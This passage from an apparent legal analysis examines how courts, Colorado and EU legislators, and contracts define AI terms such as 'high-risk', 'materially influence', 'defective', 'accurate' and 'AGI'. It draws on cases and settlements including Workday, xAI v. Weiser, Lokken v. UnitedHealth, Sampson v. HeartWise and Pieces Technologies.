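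Workday asked to take that question to the appeals court immediately, and Lin refused in July 2026 because an appeal would not speed up the case. The federal government's position is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Legislators in Colorado and the European Union have written rules specifically for AI hiring tools.

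Lin will hear the class and collective motions on March 9, 2027. The losing side can ask the appeals court for permission to immediately appeal a class ruling, but that appeal would mainly concern whether the applicants can sue together. The appeals court might not decide what "agent" means until after a trial, and it will not decide the question in this case if the parties settle first.

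## "High-risk" and "reasonable care": Colorado and the European Union

Judge Lin had to apply decades-old civil rights laws to hiring software that their drafters did not foresee. Legislators in Colorado and the European Union tried to spare judges that work by defining in advance which AI systems were "high-risk" and what their makers and users had to do. Colorado repealed its definitions before any court had decided a case under them, and the EU has postponed its own until December 2027.

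### Colorado's 2024 definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk AI system as one that made a consequential decision or was "a substantial factor" in making it. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Coloradan received education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A substantial factor was AI output that assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome".

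The "high-risk" category did not depend on how likely a system was to hurt anyone. The label only determined who had legal duties, so a carefully tested tool for screening tenants was as "high-risk" as a carelessly tested one. This made the category easier to apply than one that required a forecast of harm, but the phrase "capable of altering" was very broad, since almost anything a loan officer reads before deciding could change the decision.

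Legislators tried to narrow the category with exceptions. They exempted systems meant for a "narrow procedural task" and systems that look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing those decisions. They also exempted a list of everyday technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The list had almost no effect, because a technology that did neither was already outside the category.

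Developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that used them (deployers) had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race or disability. The act did not define "reasonable care", but it created a rebuttable presumption for lawsuits by the attorney general. The court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the act that applied to it and with any rules the attorney general added.

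Read literally, the presumption was circular, because the first requirement in each section was to use reasonable care. A judge would presumably have made it depend on the specific tasks that followed. A developer had to document its training data, its tests for bias and the system's known limitations. A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and offer them an appeal.

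The act referred to published frameworks in two places. A deployer's risk program had to be "reasonable considering" the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and a recognized framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company also had a defense if it found its own violation, for instance through adversarial testing, fixed it, and otherwise complied with both documents or an equivalent framework.

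Both documents describe how an organization should identify, measure and manage risk, but neither sets a maximum error rate or a permissible gap between groups. An employer could have followed every step while its software rejected older applicants twice as often as younger ones, and legislators did not say whether that result would rebut the presumption. Expert witnesses would have argued about it much as they argue about "reasonable" in a negligence case.

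Few judges would have had the chance to interpret these terms, though, because only the attorney general could enforce the act. The presumption and the defense applied only in the attorney general's cases. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but none of the new definitions applied there. As the only enforcer, the attorney general might have used the terms consistently, but judges would rarely have had to explain them if most cases settled.

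### The vagueness challenge and the repeal

Legislators delayed the act's start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On April 9, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Colorado. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

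Under the due process guarantee, a law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, in Mealey's, quotes xAI's complaint that legislators had not adequately defined "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". xAI argued that the act's "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement" because one official had sole power to enforce it.

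Colorado has a good answer on two of those three terms. Its law defined "high-risk" at length, even if too broadly. It based "algorithmic discrimination" on existing law, so the term was unclear only where that law is unclear, such as on whether older job applicants can sue over disparate impact. xAI's best example is "historical discrimination", which legislators never defined even though they exempted systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

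The Supreme Court's precedents also favor the state on business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court rejected a vagueness challenge from a shop that sold smoking accessories. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations, because businesses can study the rules before they act, and in laws with civil penalties. But the Court applies a stricter test when a law threatens speech, so xAI's vagueness claim would be stronger if the company could show that the act restricted what Grok says.

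A challenge to "reasonable care" itself would have been hard to win. Justice Holmes rejected a similar objection to criminal antitrust law in *Nash v. United States* (1913), observing that people's fate often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. But a negligence jury decides after someone has been injured, whereas Colorado's attorney general could have sought penalties over a risk that had not yet harmed anyone.

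The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the act "compels discrimination" in violation of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the judge granted the motion.

Accounts differ on what then stopped enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. Both may be true, and either was enough to suspend the act because nobody else could enforce it.

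Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 act would never take effect, but the effective-date clause in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) complicates that conclusion. Most of the new law, including the repeal, begins on January 1, 2027, and the old act was due to start on June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, the old act has been in effect since June 30, though nobody is enforcing it.

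That may explain why Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended and the xAI case as continuing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, warned that the case could also delay the new law. But the new text contains none of the three terms xAI called vague, so a court may never decide whether they were vague.

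### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's replacement law has no "high-risk" category. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law therefore gives courts no "reasonable care" standard to interpret. Companies instead have duties to inform people and reconsider decisions, which apply when automated decision-making technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

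An output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome. Legislators' examples of how it might do so include ranking, scoring, recommending and constraining. The 2024 act required only that the output be capable of changing the result, but the new act may require proof that it did. An expert could test this by giving recruiters the same applications with and without the software's scores and comparing whom they choose.

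A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and "reasonable" is undefined here, as it was in the wording legislators removed.

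Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Private lawsuits could still produce rulings on "materially influence". In a discrimination suit under existing Colorado law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it as intended. Both companies have reason to argue over the phrase, because the deployer bears all the liability if the court finds no material influence. Contracts that shift this liability from one company to the other are void, and complying with the new law is not a defense to a discrimination claim.

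The attorney general may further define "materially influence" by rule, using "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on August 11, 2026, a hearing on October 26, and final rules before January 1. Ogletree Deakins noted that the August draft left the standard for "materially influence" open and that the attorney general asked for public suggestions.

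An interim draft in October added a presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that it went further than the statute. Crenshaw also complained that the attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which would not bind later decisions and left both adjectives undefined. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging stronger rules.

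This settles a word's meaning faster than waiting for lawsuits, and both sides can comment on the wording, but it will not settle the meaning nationally. California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 1, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. An employer could therefore have to give notices in Denver but not in Los Angeles for the same software.

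The same rulemaking also gives a technical term a measurable meaning. Colorado's new chatbot law, which takes effect on the same day, requires companies to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines an "evidence-based method" of measuring that risk as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, sensitivity and specificity, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale.

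That is far more definite than any definition of "safe" the juries in the chatbot cases are likely to hear. But clinicians use these scales by asking set questions, while a chatbot company would mostly infer risk from ordinary conversation. A scale that works in a clinic may not be as accurate when software applies it to chat logs, so experts could still disagree about whether a company's method qualifies.

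### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates systems before they cause harm, and national authorities, not injured people, are its main enforcers. Under Article 6, there are two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Medical devices and machinery are typical examples. The second covers systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

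- biometric identification;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

Annex III is much more specific than Colorado's list. Under employment, for example, it names software intended to "analyse and filter job applications". A company can usually tell whether its product is on such a list without first deciding how much influence the product has on decisions.

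The question of influence returns in Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is available if the system is meant for at least one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
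- preparing for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work.

Colorado's 2024 exceptions copied the first and third purposes almost word for word, and its 2026 law uses nearly the same phrase about material influence. Courts in Denver and Luxembourg may therefore interpret almost identical words, and neither will have to follow the other.

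The provider (the company that develops the system) first decides whether Article 6(3) applies and must document its reasons. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to issue guidelines to help providers by February 2, 2026, but it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

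The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they state that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* describes the guidelines as non-binding "until the Court of Justice affirms them", which is not quite right. If the Court agreed with the Commission, its judgment would bind national courts, but the guidelines would remain advice. They still matter because, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, national authorities are expected to follow them. A company that departs from them can expect to have to justify doing so.

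### Harmonized standards and the new dates

Classification determines only who must meet the act's technical requirements, many of which also use open-ended terms. A high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the risks that remain after testing must be "acceptable". A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, so it has good reason to want numerical thresholds for these terms.

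Article 40 is supposed to provide one. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the Commission's request, and once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, regulators must presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption gives more guidance than Colorado's did, because it is tied to a specific technical document written for these requirements. But the standards bodies were running late, which the Commission gave as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

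Courts can also interpret harmonized standards. *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when a Dublin youth center cracked because the stone beneath its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that swells. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice about a harmonized standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard as part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to the standard did not control whether the stone was of acceptable quality under Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI system follows every standard could satisfy its regulator and still lose a contract lawsuit.

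The postponement came in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported as published and in force on July 29, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The rules for Annex III systems had been due to apply on August 2, 2026, only days after the amendments took effect.

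### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. Software ranks them by predicted performance. A recruiter reads the top 20 and hires one of those applicants, and nobody reads the other 380.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered? | Yes, it could alter the outcome | Yes, its ranking affects the outcome | Yes, it filters applications and profiles people |
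| Main duty | Reasonable care against discrimination | Notice, correction, human review | Requirements on risk, data, accuracy and oversight |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | National authorities |
| Applies from | Repealed | January 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

The employer's likely defense, that a person made the decision, is true only of the 20 applications the recruiter read. The ranking decided the other 380, since no person considered the evidence in them. Colorado's legislature lists ranking as an example of material influence. In the EU, the provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption for preparatory tasks because predicting performance from personal data is profiling, so nobody has to measure the tool's influence.

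The Colorado answer is harder if the recruiter reads all 400 applications in ranked order, because it is then unclear whether the software affects who gets the job. People tend to tire and to favor whatever they see first, but the size of that effect will vary between recruiters, and measuring it would take an experiment with shuffled lists. In the EU, the tool is high-risk either way, because its classification depends on its intended purpose.

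From January, a Colorado employer would owe an explanation to at least the 380 applicants whose applications went unread. Under the August draft rules, a notice could not just blame "internal standards or policies", and an employer that relied on a score would have to disclose it. The notice to the 21st-ranked applicant would be awkward, because that person's score may be almost identical to the 20th's and the accurate explanation is that the recruiter stopped reading. Colorado's consumer law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, or $7.6 million for 380 missing notices, although the employer would normally get 60 days to send them first.

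If all 380 asked for human review and each review took five minutes, a trained person would need almost 32 hours. If only one in ten asked, the reviews would take a little over three hours. The employer could call 32 hours commercially unreasonable but would struggle to say the same of three, so whether an applicant has this right could depend on how many others claim it. The job may also be filled before the review happens, and legislators did not explain what "reconsideration" should achieve in that case.

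Under the 2024 act, the parties would have argued about whether the employer had done enough to prevent discrimination. Suppose 100 of the 400 applicants were over 40, and two of them reached the top 20. Chance alone would put about five there. The shortfall is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is too small to establish much from one opening, but the same pattern across dozens of openings would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An expert for the state could have argued that reasonable care required the employer to pool its data across openings and check for this pattern. The employer's expert could have answered that the employer had followed its NIST-based program, which did not specify such a test. That argument will now come up only in discrimination suits.

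European applicants have some protection even before December 2027. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the Court of Justice interpreted that word in a 2023 case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The 380 applicants whose applications no one read have a good claim under that interpretation, which applies in all 27 member states.

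### "The safety that a person is entitled to expect"

None of the 400 applicants could normally claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), because it compensates for death, injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not for discrimination alone. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. The directive matters far more for cars and chatbots. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers products that reach the market by December 9, 2026.

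For newer products, the directive counts software as a product whether it comes on a disk or runs on a distant server, which settles the question that divided American judges in the chatbot cases. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Information is still not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not defective, much as an American court did with the mushroom encyclopedia. Lawyers for a chatbot company will probably argue that the chatbot's bad advice is information, so European courts could also face disputes over the line Judge Conway drew between an app's design and its ideas.

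A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but "entitled" makes it depend less on what buyers actually believed and more on what the public may legitimately demand. Relevant circumstances include the product's presentation (which could include a name like "Autopilot"), its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

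The directive does not require courts in different countries to interpret its wording by the same method. In a 2009 case about airbags that had inflated without a collision, Germany's highest civil court asked whether a safer design was feasible and weighed its cost against the danger, an approach close to the risk-utility test.

EU law gives manufacturers a defense if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can limit it. The meaning of such knowledge is a recurring dispute in American cases. The Court of Justice held in 1997 that it means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the industry's usual practice. Tesla's argument that hardly any competitor restricted driver assistance in 2019 would not satisfy that definition.

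### When the court presumes a defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. If the claim is plausible, the judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which gives European plaintiffs a limited version of American discovery. The judge must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
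- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Another presumption, aimed at complex technology, applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure and the plaintiff shows that a defect is likely. The judge must then presume the defect, the causal link or both. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The Toyota plaintiffs, who could not identify the bug behind their crashes, would have been in a good position to use this rule. But "excessively difficult" and "likely" are open to interpretation, and a manufacturer will argue that anyone with the source code and a competent expert can prove the case without the presumption.

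In *Boston Scientific* (2015), German insurers sought to recover the cost of replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that belonged to product lines with a known risk of failure. The Court of Justice held that judges could treat every device in such a group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. Because all copies of an AI model are normally identical, plaintiffs can argue that a flaw shown in one copy exists in all of them. The Court relied on how vulnerable heart patients are, so a judge might not extend the ruling to a chatbot that only occasionally gives dangerous answers.

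A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would be a strong candidate for the second presumption on the list, but because of the Act's delay, those requirements will not apply to Annex III systems for almost a year after the directive begins. Claims that a company was careless, rather than that its product was defective, stay under each country's own law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault and AI but withdrew it in 2025.

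### Court-appointed experts and the Court of Justice

Many European judges choose the expert themselves. In Germany, the judge lists the technical questions in an order and appoints a specialist to answer them in a written report. Either side may challenge the expert for bias, submit questions and require the expert to explain the report in court. A party can also hire its own specialist. The judge treats that specialist's report as part of the party's argument, but must address serious contradictions between it and the appointed expert's report. French judges usually pick from official lists and may disagree with the expert they appointed. In Ireland, the parties mainly hire their own experts. American federal judges can also appoint experts, under Rule 706, but seldom do.

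With a neutral expert, the judge doesn't have to weigh competing expert evidence, as Judge Bloom did with Moore's "empirical study" and Tesla's engineers. These cases normally have no jury, so the judge must explain in writing why a design was or wasn't defective, which no American verdict in this area has done. But one person's opinion can settle the technical meaning of a word, with less cross-examination to expose its weak points. Judges in Munich and Lyon may also appoint specialists who disagree about how much testing a language model needs. Most people who know these models well have also worked for the companies that make them.

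If the disagreement is about the law, a national judge can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort generally must. *Krone* and *Boston Scientific* both reached the Court this way. Its answer binds courts throughout the EU, so a single court can settle the meaning of "defective" for all of them. American tort law has no equivalent. The Court interprets the words and leaves the national judge to apply them to the facts. If it ruled that a chatbot must offer the safety its younger users are entitled to expect, judges could still differ on whether a particular model met that standard.

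References to the Court also take about a year and a half on average. Someone must first be harmed by a product sold after December 9, 2026, and then sue, so the Court is unlikely to rule on AI under the new directive much before 2029. In the meantime, national rulings will be easier to compare because member states must publish online their appeal courts' final judgments under the directive.

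## Contract terms: who decides a claim, what "accurate" means and when "AGI" arrives

The parties to a contract can define its terms themselves, without waiting for a legislature or a high court. They often don't, either because negotiating each definition takes time or because a vague word lets both sides sign. If a dispute later reaches court, the judge asks what they promised, and it hardly matters whether the promise was sensible. A company that promised "accurate" software can owe damages if the software isn't accurate, even if the company took every reasonable care.

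### How judges read an undefined term

American judges usually start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read alongside the rest of the contract. If only one reading is reasonable, the judge applies it, and an appeals court would decide the question afresh. If more than one reading is reasonable, the term is ambiguous, and the jury, or the trial judge if there is no jury, decides what the parties meant. They use outside evidence such as drafts, emails and how each side behaved before the dispute.

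States disagree about when courts can consider that evidence. New York's highest court held in *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990) that a party can't use outside evidence to make a clear contract look ambiguous. In California, Justice Traynor's opinion in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968) requires judges to at least consider such evidence even if the words look clear. An email in which both sides agreed what "accurate" meant might therefore decide a case in California but never reach a jury in New York.

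Judges more readily accept evidence of trade usage, meaning a sense that people in a line of business regularly give a word. This matters for AI because some ordinary words have technical senses. To an engineer, "accuracy" usually means the share of all answers that are correct. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate in that sense but not in the everyday sense, because it misses every case. An expert may describe the usage but may not tell jurors what the contract legally requires.

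The classic trade usage case is *Frigaliment Importing v. B.N.S. International Sales* (1960). A Swiss company had ordered frozen "chicken" from a New York seller and found that the heavier birds were old ones, suitable for stewing. Its witnesses testified that "chicken" meant a young bird in the trade, but Judge Henry Friendly noticed that one of them wrote "broiler" in his own orders when he wanted young birds. Federal grading rules used "chicken" for birds of any age, and the seller would have lost money supplying young ones at the agreed price. Friendly found that the buyer had not met its burden of proving the narrower meaning. A customer suing over a "hallucination rate" would have the same burden and probably weaker evidence, since AI vendors have used the phrase for only a few years.

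When a term is still unclear, judges may interpret it against the party that wrote it. Many treat this as a last resort. Judges seldom do it when two large companies negotiated the text, but they do it readily with insurance policies, which customers can't negotiate.

### *Lokken*: who "makes" a coverage decision

That last rule could matter in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action about Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. The plaintiffs are patients, and the estates of patients, whose insurer denied coverage for care after a serious illness or injury. UnitedHealth wrote in its policies that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, based partly on "the appropriateness of care and service". The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict made the decisions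 instead.

Judge John Tunheim summarized the allegations against UnitedHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the person needs. The plaintiffs alleged that employees had to follow the estimates or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth denied using the program at all.

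The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 percent of denials are overturned on appeal, but that figure counts only the denials that patients appealed. If one patient in 100 appeals and nine in ten of them win, appeals have shown about 0.9 percent of all denials to be wrong, and we can't tell from them how many of the rest were wrong.

Patients must normally finish Medicare's four-level appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. If that is true, the company could have kept its sentence about physicians from reaching a judge.

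Federal standards for these plans displace state law on the same subject, so Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. Deciding the bad faith claim, for example, would have required him to rule on whether it was reasonable to deny the care and to use nH Predict in doing so, and Medicare regulations already govern how insurers make coverage decisions. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith because they require a court only to compare the company's conduct with its own documents. The plaintiffs can therefore argue about who made the decisions, but not about whether using an algorithm was reasonable.

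The sentence is harder to apply than the ruling suggests. If a doctor signs a denial after looking at the program's estimate for a minute, UnitedHealth can argue that a physician decided, while the plaintiffs can argue that the doctor only approved the program's answer without considering whether the care was appropriate. Useful evidence would include how often staff departed from the estimates and how long they spent on each file. But the more closely a court examines how much thought a doctor has to give, the closer it comes to regulating coverage decisions, which Tunheim held state law may not do.

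Any doubt about the wording should count against UnitedHealth as its author. But federal regulators supply insurers with model text for much of this document, and a judge may be slower to blame an insurer for words it had to copy. The plaintiffs also have to show that the broken promise caused a loss, which may be small if a careful physician would have refused the same care.

In March 2025, Pappas (2025), a lawyer for UnitedHealth, wrote to Tunheim for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling. The case went on, and the court refused to limit discovery, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, covers a broad discovery order and reports the position of Optum, the UnitedHealth business whose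 subsidiary built the program. Optum calls nH Predict a care-support tool and maintains that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. This defense is narrower than denying any use of the program, and it makes the meaning of "make decisions" more important.

Humana faces a similar class action in Kentucky, where a federal judge ruled on its motion to dismiss (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). A contract claim there would depend on Humana's wording, so even a final judgment about UnitedHealth's wording might not help Humana's members.

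### *Sampson v. HeartWise*: a license that left the decision to the clinic

A clause about who decides can also protect a software company. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labeled each result "normal" or "abnormal". Sampson's heart ultrasound came back "normal", and according to his mother a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. He died that October of a congenital heart condition.

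His widow sued both companies and the clinic's doctors. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld summary judgment for HeartWise on negligence (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Justia). Under clause 2.4 of the license, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The justices concluded that the doctors were responsible for reading scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to a cardiologist. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its protocols, the rules the software used to sort the results.

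The ruling does not establish that such a clause protects a developer whose software gets a result wrong, because Sampson's widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered bad data, used inaccurate protocols or designed the program carelessly. Her cardiology expert said he was not criticizing HeartWise, because the program suited people in their fifties and the clinic should not have used it on a 29-year-old. Sampson had never agreed to the license. The court used the license, together with testimony about what the company did, as evidence of what HeartWise had taken on. If HeartWise had in practice been making diagnoses, the clause would have been much weaker evidence.

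The experts agreed that "screening" means looking for warning signs and does not include diagnosis. They found "comprehensive", which HeartWise used in its brochure, harder to define. The widow's family-medicine expert, Jared Ellis, testified that the word "could be interpreted as either side of the equation". HeartWise could fairly think that its full set of tests was comprehensive, while the family could think the tests ruled out the disease they feared. HeartWise also advertised an end to "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", which made the family's reading easier to reach.

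The court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because a juror could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. Justice Greg Cook dissented on this point. The only evidence from Sampson himself was a clinic form on which he wrote that he had heard of the program from his sister, a nurse. HeartWise won on the contract it had written for the clinic, but the fraud claim over its advertising to patients went back to the trial court.

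### Pieces Technologies and the undefined accuracy rate

Texas settled allegations about similar advertising with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarizing patient records and drafting clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is an output that is false or misleading. The two figures are equal, so a hospital would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe" and what the 100,000 refers to.

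Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for hospitals. If the rate of less than one severe error per 100,000 counted summaries, no more than about 54 should have contained a severe error. If it counted individual statements, and each summary had 50, there could have been 2,700 severe errors. To verify either rate with 95 percent confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries or statements and find no severe errors.

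The attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have violated the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Texas Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced the agreement on September 18, 2024. The main terms were these:

- If Pieces advertises an accuracy metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law blog. Holland & Knight (2024) adds that an ordinary person must be able to notice and understand the disclosure.
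- Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains.
- The agreement lasts five years. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

Pieces paid no penalty and denied any violation. Legal Newsline reported that the company accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement in his press release. Pieces still says it stated its hallucination rate accurately, and nobody has ruled on whether it did.

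Texas made the company publish its own definition of a severe hallucination instead of setting one, so two vendors could satisfy the same terms with rates that a hospital can't compare. The settlement also binds only its parties, so a rival that advertises an unexplained rate does not breach it. The state filed the settlement in court for approval, but a judge's approval sets no precedent. Hospitals that bought the software are not parties either, and they would have to sue under their own contracts and prove from scratch that the figure was wrong. Lawyers for other vendors may still advise clients to follow the terms, since the attorney general has shown what would satisfy him.

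### The "AGI" clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a harder term to define, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match or surpass people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft's commercial rights depended on whether AGI had arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). An early date would have favored OpenAI over Microsoft, and OpenAI's published position was that its own board would decide.

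The charter's definition of AGI would have been very hard to litigate, because experts would have had to agree on which work is economically valuable, how to weigh one occupation against another, and whether a system counts as highly autonomous if a person needs to check its output.

The companies reportedly adopted a financial test in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, the systems also had to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. An accountant can measure profits, but the reported test was the "ability" to generate them, which has to be forecast, and this raises a problem much like the dispute over an autodialer's "capacity". The test also measured the wrong thing, because a sufficiently popular chatbot might have passed it, while a system that cured diseases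 but earned nothing would have failed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, the agreement was so opaque, and so much money depended on it, that the theoretical debate over AGI was almost bound to become a contract dispute.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). They also made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service still depended on the panel or the arrival of AGI.

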